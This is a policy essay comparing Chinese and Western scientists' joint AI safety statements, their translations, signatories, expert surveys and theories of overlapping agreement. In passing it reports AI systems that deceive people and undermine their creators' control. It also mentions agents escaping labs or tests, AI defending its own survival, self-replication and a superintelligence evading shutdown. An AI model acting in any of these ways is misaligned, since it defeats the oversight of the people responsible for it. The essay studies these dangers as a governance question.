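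The Chinese translation softens some of these mechanisms. "Tripwires" becomes "early-warning trigger points" in one passage, which keeps the meaning, but "warning mechanisms" (预警机制) in another. A tripwire triggers a response, whereas a state can ignore a warning. The safety case is translated variously as an argument, a "safety case" and a "safety report", and a developer can file a report without convincing anyone. In the English, states would "mutually enforce" standards, while in the Chinese they "supervise one another" (相互监督). The translation keeps the reward and penalty, as well as the example of making market access depend on compliance. An official who wanted to weaken the plan could find some support in the Chinese wording, but would have to ignore the surrounding sentences.

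In the Venice text, the signatories propose that states could help to establish that engineers have "an individual duty to protect the public interest", like that of doctors and lawyers. The Chinese version is just as clear, with 个人责任 for individual responsibility and 公众利益 for the public interest. Under such a norm, a researcher who finds that an AI agent has escaped from a state laboratory would have a duty to the people in the neighbouring hospital that doesn't depend on her superiors. The signatories don't say whether this duty would outweigh an order to keep quiet, and since states would help to establish it, a state could easily write in an exception for itself.

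The first paragraph of the English text refers to loss of "human" control. The Chinese uses 失控, "loss of control", which is idiomatic and doesn't change the meaning. The term has since reached the top of the Chinese government. MIRI quotes Xi as saying in 2026 that measures to "forestall loss of control" need constant refinement. This is consistent with Zhang's claim about the scientists' influence, though Xi's drafters could have got the idea from the press.

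### Well-being in the Shanghai title

The Shanghai statement has a longer title in Chinese, roughly "Ensuring the Alignment and Human Control of Advanced AI Systems, to Safeguard Human Well-being". The Chinese word for "well-being" here is 福祉. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had used the same word in 2023, in the phrase 人类共同福祉, to describe the goal of AI development, and the official English translation of that phrase also uses "wellbeing". IDAIS's English headline for the Shanghai meeting is about "misalignment risk", and its English summary describes the aim as keeping AI controllable and in line with human intentions and values.

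Unlike the English summary, the Chinese title gives a reason for wanting control, though a very broad one. 福祉 can mean "welfare", "well-being" or "flourishing", which aren't quite the same. A welfare economist might be content with a population that is healthy and well fed while AI makes all its decisions, but someone who cares about flourishing would probably want people to run their own lives as well. The title partly addresses this by also calling for human control, but it doesn't specify which humans should have it.

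In Shanghai, the signatories warned about AI systems that deceive people. In the sentence that IDAIS displays in English, they emphasise that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. Control here belongs to the creators, mostly companies, while in the Chinese title it belongs to humanity. This difference doesn't matter when a system deceives everyone, but it would matter if a company and the public wanted different things from the system.

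Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times, used its own vocabulary to report the meeting. It wrote that AI more intelligent than people might escape control or be used by "lawbreakers" (不法分子), a word that defines misuse by illegality rather than harm. It also called the Beijing red lines a "headband spell" (紧箍咒). In the novel *Journey to the West*, the monk Tripitaka recites this spell to punish his powerful, unruly disciple, the Monkey King, by tightening a gold band around his head. The image of controlling a stronger being is reassuring because the spell always works in the novel, but the text the scientists had just signed in Shanghai was about AI systems that undermine such control.

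### London and the malicious outsider

Unlike the other four, the London statement concentrates on "non-state actors", from terrorist groups to lone individuals, who could soon do what only states could do before. It mentions loss of control near the end, as one of the risks ahead. The signatories predicted in April 2026 that such actors, even with very few resources, would gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. They expected the same development in biology, but more slowly. They reported that in two years the best AI systems had gone from well below experts with doctorates to above them in answering open questions, writing laboratory protocols and finding faults in experiments.

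The scientists want governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber ability at which a model must undergo tests and may have to wait for release. These levels should be set in a "legal compact" because voluntary promises are not enough. Defenders of computer networks should get the strongest models early, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. For models that anyone can download, developers should remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, which is one of the few protections that might still work after release. Companies that make DNA to order should have to screen customers' orders. The scientists also argue that a disaster would do to AI what Chernobyl did to nuclear power, and that the benefits of AI would be lost as well.

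This is the easiest of the five texts for a government to like, because the signatories ask states to stop other people from acquiring powers that states already have. An intelligence agency that used AI to attack a foreign hospital would break many other rules, but it is not the danger the signatories describe.

The Chinese translation in Tsinghua AIR's notice makes the state's position stronger still, in a footnote. In the English, non-state actors are people and groups outside government who both intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese defines them as actors without government authorisation (未经政府授权), whose motives include ideology and economic gain. A few cases show the difference:

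| Case | English footnote | Chinese footnote |
|---|---|---|
| A gang steals from a bank | Included | Included |
| A private gang attacks a foreign power station with its government's permission | Included | Not included |
| A student uses AI, without permission, to test her own university's network for weaknesses | Not included, as she means no misuse | Included |
| An exile uses AI to get banned news past the censors | Depends on what counts as misuse | Included, with an ideological motive |

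The body of the text in both languages is about *malicious* non-state actors, so the Chinese footnote alone doesn't make the student or the exile a target. But the gang with a permit passes the test set at the beginning. A government that sponsored the gang could claim to follow the Chinese version while plainly breaking the English one. The footnote would need rewriting before it could serve as a treaty definition.

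The English version of the London statement calls for leading countries to develop "domestic" capacity to evaluate AI, while the Chinese version calls for 自主 capacity, meaning independent or self-reliant. 自主 is also the first half of 自主可控, the formula for technology that China controls without foreign suppliers. The word is harmless when applied to a testing laboratory, and perhaps even sensible, since a country that can only test models with another country's tools has to trust that country. But elsewhere the translator narrowed a phrase that could have had a political meaning. Cyberattacks endanger "national security" in the English version but only "national security systems" (国家安全系统) in the Chinese, which sounds like a reference to computers rather than public opinion.

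The closing figures also differ, apparently by mistake. The English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, about a tenth of the money and ten times the lives. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, and even good translators make mistakes when converting them. Apparently nobody caught the error, though the signatories' own institute published the text, which suggests that few people had compared the two versions.

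### Which value words appear

A comparison of the Oxford, Venice and London texts in both languages, and of the Beijing text in English, gives this picture:

| Word | Oxford | Beijing (English) | Venice | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity (人类) | Both languages | Yes | Both languages | Chinese only, as "human society" |
| Human control (人类控制) | Both languages | "Loss of control", and human approval and oversight | English; the Chinese has "loss of control" | "Loss of control" in both |
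| Rights (权利, 权益, 人权) | Neither | No | Neither | Neither |
| Democracy (民主) | Neither | No | Neither | Neither |
| Harmony (和谐) | Neither | No | Neither | Neither |
| People-centred (以人为本) | Neither | No | Neither | Neither |
| Development (发展) | Of AI | Of AI | Of AI | Of AI and the life sciences |

The joint statements come closest to mentioning harmony in a Venice proposal that "harmonizes" company policies, where the Chinese version uses 统一和协调 ("unify and coordinate"). User privacy, which the London signatories want to protect while companies monitor their models for misuse, is the closest the statements come to an individual right. Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed the Venice text although it doesn't mention human rights.

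The joint statements contain none of the typical political words of either side, Chinese or liberal. The Chinese government uses more of this vocabulary than the scientists do. In its 2023 initiative, the Foreign Ministry wrote of people-centred AI and listed democracy and freedom among humanity's common values. The scientists may have left such words out for practical reasons, since each meeting lasted only two or three days and defining democracy could have taken all of that time. They may also have thought that humanity's survival needed no further justification.

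In Oxford and Beijing the signatories feared for the human species, and in Venice for "all of humanity". The English version of the London text does not use the word "humanity" and instead describes risks to societies, infrastructure and public health. The change follows from the London text's subject, since a hacked power grid threatens a city and not the species. The demand for funding also became less exact. In Oxford and again in Beijing, the scientists wanted at least a third of AI research spending to go to safety, but in Venice they asked for a "significant fraction" of global spending.

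### Who signed, and how often

The number of names grew from 19 in Oxford to 32 in Shanghai. Only 4 of the 19 in Oxford worked at Chinese institutions, but 13 of the 24 in Beijing did. The table shows the first four meetings, according to IDAIS's lists:

| Signatory | Oxford | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
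| Zeng Yi | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Xue Lan | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fu Ying | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Huang Tiejun | – | Yes | – | – |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gillian Hadfield | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max Tegmark | Yes | – | – | Yes |

Zhang Hongjiang is the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, heads the Future of Life Institute. Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin signed again in London, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Yao is the only scientist at a Chinese institution who has signed all five statements, and he provides much of the continuity on the Chinese side.

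A name missing from the list of signatories is weak evidence that the person disagreed with the statement. Zhang Ya-Qin helped to convene the Venice meeting, attended it and praised the series afterwards, so his absence from the list may be an oversight. Tsinghua AIR counted more than twenty participants at the first meeting, but only some of them signed. People may also not have signed because they were ill, busy or under instructions from an employer.

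Some signatories work for companies that the statements' proposals would regulate. Li Hang of ByteDance and Zhang Peng of the AI company Zhipu signed the Beijing statement on red lines. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. He thereby endorsed the demand to keep safety research out of the geostrategic competition, while Anthropic argues that democracies must win that competition. The two positions are compatible if rivals can share safety research and still compete on everything else.

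### Other joint texts

Scientists from both sides have also signed texts that cover consent and rights more fully. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Yao and reportedly Zhang Ya-Qin signed in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that development can proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". "Safely and controllably" is nearly a translation of 安全可控, though the match may be unintended.

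The second condition, public buy-in, has no counterpart in the Oxford, Beijing, Venice or London statements, in which experts convince regulators and the public benefits but is not consulted. A government could claim buy-in without a democratic process by citing a survey, and most of the volunteers who answered the 2021 survey in China already favoured building strong AI. Elections, referendums and free debate would be better evidence, but the one-sentence demand requires none of them. It also doesn't specify which country's public has to agree. If Americans opposed superintelligence and the Chinese supported it, the text would not settle whether a laboratory in Shanghai could go ahead.

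The Global Call for AI Red Lines goes further in the liberal direction by listing "systematic human rights violations" among its dangers, alongside engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. Zeng Yi endorsed the call, as did Bengio and Russell. In his comment on the campaign's website, he wrote that red lines need "unity of knowing and acting" from both humans and AI. This is a doctrine of the Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming (知行合一), who held that someone who fails to do what is right doesn't really know what is right. A Chinese scientist could therefore support a text that mentions human rights and give a Confucian reason for doing so. The call treats human rights violations as a risk that AI may increase, so a government can condemn them without admitting that it has committed any.

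The Singapore Consensus is a research plan, so it needs hardly any values to justify it. Agreeing that a question deserves study is much easier than agreeing on a ban, and it doesn't oblige anyone to stop anything. More than 100 experts from eleven countries agreed on the first version in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* (2025). They covered only general-purpose AI and concentrated on oversight and control, not on building better models. Contributors to the Singapore meetings include Huang Minlie of Tsinghua and researchers from American companies. The May 2026 edition is still a research agenda.

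Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh issued the joint statement of their research network, AIR Net (2025), in November 2025 at a conference of the Alliance of International Science Organizations in the Belt and Road Region. Its first audience was therefore much less Western than the one at Ditchley Park. They place the burden on researchers themselves, whereas the IDAIS signatories mostly tell governments and companies what to do and only briefly mention a duty for individual engineers, in Venice. Ó hÉigeartaigh had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai four months earlier, but Zeng's name isn't on it.

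## What surveys, text studies and public behaviour show about beliefs

Each IDAIS statement shows what two or three dozen people were willing to sign. To find out what a wider group believes, researchers have compared official documents, collected public remarks and sent out questionnaires. Much of this evidence concerns governments, companies or the public, so it is weaker evidence about scientists than it first seems.

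### Three comparisons of texts

*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares China's 2019 list of eight governance principles, which begins with harmony, with a European list of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Official expert groups wrote both. Fung and Etienne argue that the two documents use similar words but take different approaches. The European experts write that AI "must" be fair, while the Chinese experts ask developers to remove prejudice "as much as possible". Under fairness, the European experts want to protect groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people, while the Chinese experts want to narrow the gaps between regions. The European text protects people's data from both companies and the state, but the Chinese text protects it only from companies and criminals.

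Fung and Etienne trace these differences to a Confucian trust in virtuous rulers and an Enlightenment suspicion of power, which totalitarianism reinforced in Europe. The differences in wording are real, but comparing two documents isn't enough to test this explanation. One-party rule would explain the privacy clause at least as well as Confucian trust in rulers does. Japan, which they also discuss, doesn't fit the explanation well either. The Japanese share much of the Confucian heritage, yet they trust their government less than Germans trust theirs and are still fairly optimistic about AI.

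The explanation is weakest for scientists. As Fung and Etienne point out, AI researchers in China, the United States and Europe learn from a common curriculum, and Chinese reformers were already rejecting Confucius in favour of "Mr. Science" in 1919. Fung and Etienne also wrote in 2021 that Chinese governance deals with what AI is doing rather than what it might become. That claim is now out of date, because TC260 has addressed what AI might become in every version of its Framework.

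Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by senior scientists, company experts and officials. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and kept the statements that acknowledged extreme dangers. Because they selected for concern, their collection can show that some prominent people in China share it, but not how common it is. They say they did not aim to be systematic.

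Some Chinese experts have expressed serious concerns about AI. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. Zhang Ya-Qin compared AI to nuclear technology and said that humanity might have done better not to discover uranium and radium. Fang Binxing, best known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, warned in 2020 of disaster if AI systems came to defend their own "right to survive".

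For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages. Nearly all were by governments and companies. The team selected 430 passages and graded how far the two countries agreed on each subject.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users can't see how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting interested groups |
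| Moderate | Fragile systems; bias; unexplainable decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Audits; licensing; watermarks; tests of models |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; pilot projects |

The two countries agree most on reliability, where values matter least because nobody wants an unreliable product. Consistent with Fung and Etienne's findings, the countries agree least on privacy, where a citizen's claims can conflict with the state's.

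The "moderate" grade for dangerous capabilities hides a difference in what counts as danger. A Chinese state research academy tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, which it classed as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 order on AI focused on how much AI adds to a weapon-maker's abilities beyond what the internet already offers. A chatbot that repeats a school textbook's paragraph on nerve gas could therefore fail the Chinese test while meeting the American standard.

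Siddiqui and colleagues do not report how often their graders disagreed. They collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material comes from Biden's executive order, which President Trump has since rescinded. The lead author works for the Safe AI Forum, which supports IDAIS and so has an interest in finding common ground.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) update part of the comparison in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The six authors, four of whom work at Chinese universities, find that TC260's Framework, the European code of practice and Californian law all cover weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But the authors conclude that China's existing rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary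 security failures. This conclusion carries some weight because they want to persuade Chinese regulators to go further and have good reason to stress the progress those regulators have already made.

### Two surveys and an older one

In the 2021 survey by Zeng and Sun, most participants favoured developing strong AI, and most also saw an existential risk in it. Only some of the 1,032 participants were scientists. AI scholars made up 14 percent, and another 15 percent developed AI technology. The largest group, 38 percent, came from other professions.

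The most useful answers came from 63 people with honours from China's main AI and computing bodies. About 79 percent of them thought people should develop strong AI, and 72 percent thought it would pose an existential risk. The second figure is four points higher than for all participants, but the gap would disappear if two or three people had answered differently. Still, these answers suggest that senior Chinese researchers were not dismissing the danger, even before ChatGPT. Only three of the 63 expected AI that can act for itself to reach human level by 2030.

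When Zeng and Sun asked participants to describe the risks in their own words, the most common worry was that people could not control strong AI. Others mentioned unemployment, inequality and "machine tyranny". These answers are better evidence of what participants believe AI could cause than of the principles they hold.

AI Impacts, an American research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. Its latest results, published in September 2026, come from answers given in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, the group invited 19,874 people who had published in leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. On average, they gave an 18 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10 percent,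 up from 5 percent a year earlier.

These averages combine researchers from different countries, so they can't show whether Chinese and Western researchers differ. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, and someone who cares about survival might rate these very differently from someone who cares about agency. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to.

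Answers to such questions depend heavily on wording. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for even odds was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes such framing effects as a general weakness of expert surveys, along with the risk of oversampling people who are optimistic about their field.

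An earlier survey round does allow a regional comparison. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reported that, among researchers surveyed in 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level machine intelligence in about 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in about 74. Five years later, Zeng and Sun found that their Chinese participants expected strong AI somewhat later than scholars in a foreign survey did. The results point in opposite directions, probably in part because the first survey sampled authors at top conferences and the second sampled a mixture of professions. Both are now dated, but they are a good reason to distrust claims about "the Chinese view" of when AI will arrive.

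### Disagreement among Chinese experts

Andrew Yao has told a Shanghai audience that humanity may be eliminated, but many of the engineers who build China's models seem less alarmed. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that some at the top Chinese laboratories consider an existential threat distant, partly because their laboratories still trail American ones by months or more. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the newspaper that staff at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" and that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society.

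According to Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI*, Qian has also written that Chinese researchers tend to imagine general AI arriving slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. A slow arrival would give people more time to notice and correct mistakes, so an engineer who expects it can be calmer than Yao while caring about the same things.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, told Thompson that he takes Chinese companies' ambitions more seriously than most observers do. DeepSeek and Moonshot both say they aim for general AI, and a leaked transcript of an investors' meeting in May 2026 suggests that DeepSeek's founder means it. Chorzempa thinks the Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment and security. If so, low spending on safety in China doesn't prove a lack of concern, because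 the laboratories may simply be free-riding, as often happens with public goods.

Zhu Songchun, who heads an institute for general AI in Beijing, argued in January 2025 that China should not simply copy the American focus on language models that need vast amounts of data and computing power. CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of his interview, mentions modelling human cognition and learning from "small data" among the alternatives. Someone who doubts that language models are the best route to general AI has less reason to fear the next version of them. Zhu also described the race as a struggle to control the narrative.

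However, people who think general AI is far off aren't always relaxed about it. Zeng Yi also thought it was far off, according to China Daily's *Zeng Yi talks about potential breakthroughs in scientific AI* (2025), yet few people in China have warned about it more often.

Officials rank the dangers differently again. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, Thorbecke notes that the state security minister's essay of September 2026 puts social stability first and cyberthreats second, and doesn't mention human extinction. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, Kuo imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. A government that trusts this plan has little reason to worry about superintelligence. Zeng would reply that a superintelligence would anticipate the plan.

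ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a survey of more than 3,000 Chinese internet users by the research institute of Tencent, a technology company. Nearly 80 percent feared that AI would devalue their professional skills.

### Kyle Chan's argument

In September 2026 Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argued that Western AI safety experts too often assume China shares their worries. Neither China's political leaders nor the founders of its AI companies describe AI as a threat to humanity's existence in the way Sam Altman of OpenAI has. Chan thinks the main reason is technical. Chinese companies have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they believe rapid AI self-improvement is a long way off, and policymakers seem to agree. Their more urgent fears are deepfakes of leaders, forbidden remarks about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and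 a mass movement that could topple the Party, so they see no reason to slow down.

Several facts count against the broad version of this claim. Zheng Nanning, who warned about self-improving AI, and Yu Xiaohui, who warned about weapons of mass destruction, were both close to the government. Concordia AI reports that Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety with Chen Jining, a Politburo member, and with a vice minister of science. Chan himself mentions that Xi spoke of "loss of control" in July 2026, and that a senior cybersecurity official later warned of "extreme loss of control" after AI agents escaped from tests in the United States.

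But these facts don't show that extinction ranks high among Beijing's priorities. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at the 2025 World AI Conference, out of more than 100, and 15 the year before, which is a steady but minority interest. Chan's ranking of official priorities also agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found in the regulations.

His argument is much weaker as a description of scientists, about whom he says very little. Yao and Zeng can fear extinction while the cyberspace regulator worries about chatbots and Taiwan. Chan's explanation also implies that part of the difference is temporary. If Chinese companies are calm because they expect rapid AI self-improvement to come late, evidence that it is coming soon should alarm them too, although it would not change an official's mind about Tiananmen Square.

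### When people say what they don't believe

People under political pressure sometimes state opinions they don't hold, which the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification". A statement is weaker evidence of belief when people who don't believe it are likely to make it anyway.

We can learn more about scientists' beliefs from Yao's departure from official language than from a dozen speeches that follow it. An example with invented numbers illustrates why. Suppose half of China's AI scientists think "safe and controllable" is the right goal for AI. If 90 percent of them use the phrase in public, and 85 percent of the others do too because everybody does, then hearing a scientist use it raises the probability that he believes it only from 50 to 51 percent. Now suppose half of them fear extinction, and 30 percent of those say so in public, compared with 3 percent of the rest. Hearing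 a scientist give that warning raises the probability that he believes it from 50 to 91 percent.

Pollsters use list experiments to estimate how many people hold a view they may not admit to. Suppose a pollster wants to know how many Chinese researchers think that no government should use AI to watch its critics. She randomly divides 1,000 of them into two groups. The first group reads three harmless statements, such as "I have worked abroad", and the second reads the same three plus the sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements he agrees with. If the average is 1.4 in the first group and 1.9 in the second, the difference of 0.5 means that about half of the researchers agree with the sensitive statement. If only 20 percent had said so when asked directly, about 30 percent were hiding their view. The pollster can tell that a particular researcher agrees with the sensitive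 statement only if he reports agreeing with all four.

*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) compared direct questions with list experiments in China. More than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support between 50 and 70 percent. The true figure may be lower, since some people probably don't trust even this method. An earlier study, *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019), found a gap of about 25 points, and more self-censorship among wealthy and urban people.

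Both teams surveyed citizens rather than scientists and asked about the regime rather than AI, so we should not subtract 25 points from the answers Zeng and Sun received. Fear of superintelligence is not a dangerous opinion in China, so respondents probably answered their question about existential risk more candidly than they would have answered one about surveillance.

The method also needs a large sample. If the counts have a standard deviation of about 0.9, which is plausible with four statements, the margin of error for 1,000 researchers is roughly 11 percentage points either way. For the 63 honoured experts it would be about 44 points, and for the 13 people at Chinese institutions who signed in Beijing the result would be too imprecise to use.

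For small groups, behaviour that takes money and effort is a better guide. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 leading models for signs that they were approaching its red lines and published the results. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and cyberattacks but has not published the results. Such tests require money and skilled staff, so they are better evidence of concern than a slogan. A laboratory might still run them for its reputation, but that is less plausible when it doesn't publish them.

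### Employers, funders and governments in the West

Western researchers also have reasons to say things they don't quite believe. Chinese critics of Anthropic say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, says they understate it. In a post quoted by Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but if either Coxon or the critics are right, the companies' public statements are a poor measure of what their staff think.

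SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews by Palisade Research, an American non-profit. In the series, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites people to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more, which he calls absurdly high, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the danger. He may well be right about his work, but anyone in his job would like to believe the same. Palisade found its twelve interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, so the series has the same weakness as Wasil and Durgin's quotations.

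Employers can also give staff a financial reason not to speak candidly. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

Funders mostly influence the field subtly, by choosing whom to support. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation concerned about catastrophic risks, gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to launch Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Russell already held his views before the grant. But a field with many such grants will contain a larger share of people who fear catastrophe than computer science as a whole, and they will be the ones with time to attend dialogues.

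Governments influence the words scientists use. In February 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, said that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". A month later, Wired reported that the institute overseeing American AI testing had removed "AI safety" from its agreement with outside researchers. American scientists who want federal contracts now have a reason to write "security" and mention China, regardless of what they believe about either.

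A Western critic of the government's AI policy usually risks a grant or a job, while a Chinese critic may risk prison. But the problem of interpretation is similar, and so is the remedy. A pollster could give two random groups of employees at the American laboratories the same harmless statements, add "My employer should stop training more powerful models" to one group's list, and ask each person only how many statements they agree with. The laboratories have thousands of employees, enough for a useful answer.

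## Shared principle, separate reasons or shared wording

Even if all the signatories answered a survey candidly, it would not establish what kind of agreement they have. People can support the same rule for a shared reason, for different but compatible reasons, or because they have not noticed that they interpret it differently. Philosophers and lawyers have studied such agreements closely, mostly in religion and constitutional law.

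### Agreeing on the rule but not the reason

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how people with opposed religions and philosophies could keep supporting the same basic laws, even if one group gained enough votes to overrule the rest. His answer, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), was an "overlapping consensus", in which each group accepts the same principles of justice for reasons found in its own beliefs. For example, a Christian may support religious freedom because God wants faith to be freely given, while a follower of John Stuart Mill may support it because people live better when they choose for themselves.

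Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other where neither could win, but either side would have stopped once it became dominant. In an overlapping consensus, people keep to the principles even when the balance of power shifts in their favour. Bengio and Russell pass part of this test, since the limits they ask for would first bind American laboratories, which are ahead. The Chinese signatories haven't faced it yet, and we would learn a lot from whether they still wanted the red lines if China's laboratories were two years ahead.

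Rawls was writing about citizens of a constitutional democracy and the basic structure of their society, so his term only loosely fits a short list of rules for machines. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considered smaller agreements in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (*Harvard Law Review*, 1995). He observed that judges who disagree about the foundations of law can often agree on the result of a case and on a modest rule that explains it. Similarly, people may want to protect an endangered species because they think nature has value in itself, because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, or because it might yield a medicine. Sunstein recommends turning to particulars when people disagree about abstractions, whereas Rawls looks for agreement in abstract principles.

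He also described the reverse case, an incompletely *specified* agreement, in which people agree on an abstraction such as equality but not on what it requires. The joint statements contain both kinds. A Confucian, a utilitarian and a general could all accept the rule "No AI should copy itself without explicit human approval", and they would mostly recognise a violation. Everybody also accepts that "AI must remain under human control", but they stop agreeing when a hard case arises, and if they would disagree about nearly every case, they share only the wording.

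Chinese and European security experts seem to have learned by experience to move from general questions to specific ones, as Sunstein suggests. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Geneva held four meetings in 2024 and 2025. According to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the participants began by sorting risks into categories and then moved on to scenarios. In one, a military AI system misidentifies a civilian ship. The experts worried about poor training data, automated decisions and the lack of an agreed way for countries to contact each other after such an incident. They still had different priorities, but people don't need a theory of human dignity to agree that a civilian ship should not be attacked.

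The best-known description of such an agreement comes from the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain. In 1947, while a UN commission was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO separately asked thinkers from many traditions about the basis of human rights. In his introduction to the resulting book, Maritain retold a story about a meeting where someone was amazed that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why". People often credit the line to Maritain, but he was quoting others. He thought such practical agreement was real and worth having.

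China's delegate on the drafting commission, P. C. Chang, took a similar approach. He argued against grounding the first article in God or nature, so that countries with other traditions could accept it. Mary Ann Glendon recounts in *A World Made New* (2001) that he also proposed adding the Confucian idea of *ren* (仁), an awareness of other people as fellow human beings. The English text ended up with "conscience", which suggests an inner voice more than a relation between people.

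Leaving the reasons for rights out of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights contributed to later division over which rights should be binding. The Declaration listed civil and political rights together with economic and social ones, but states wrote two separate treaties when they turned the list into binding law. The United States has ratified only the treaty on civil and political rights, while China has ratified only the one on economic, social and cultural rights, although it signed the other in 1998.

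### The argument that only the words agree

A sceptic about the IDAIS statements could argue as follows:

1. The signatories understand the central terms differently, above all *anquan* and "human control".
2. They leave out the values they would argue about, such as rights, democracy and harmony.
3. Some of them can't safely dissent in public, so their silence doesn't show that they agree.
4. The statements are therefore evidence of shared wording and nothing more.

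All three premises are largely true, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

The first premise matters less for the disaster the scientists mostly write about, an AI that nobody can stop. One scientist may think an AI is under human control when the state controls it, another when its operator does, and a third when the public does through elected representatives. An AI that nobody can stop is out of control by all three standards. The translations also matter little here, since few of their differences would let a government follow one version while breaking the other. The scientists would disagree about less extreme cases, though. If an AI ignored its operator and obeyed a ministry, the first scientist would consider it under control and the second would not.

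People leave values out of a text because they disagree about them or because the subject doesn't call for them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and doesn't need to mention democracy. A fair test is whether adding the missing value would change any verdict. Adding "democracy" to the red line on self-replication would change very little, and the omission is similarly harmless for most of the other red lines. It is serious for the general aim of "human control", because adding democracy there would change a great deal. At least one Chinese signatory, Zeng Yi, didn't need these values left out in order to sign, since he also endorsed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which mentions human rights violations.

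The third premise is the sceptic's strongest. Concealed preferences could explain why Chinese scientists say so little about surveillance. But no official line required the demand that foreign auditors judge China's AI regulations before China gets access to markets, so concealed preferences explain that demand poorly.

Chinese scientists who don't want to warn about AI risks can also respectably argue for development instead. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. At a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026, he rejected the American executives' calls to slow down and said that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Xue Lan, who moderated the session and has signed three IDAIS statements, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when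 a model will cross the limits set for it. Neither man contradicted the government, and a scientist who can say what Gao said is under little pressure to sign warnings about extinction.

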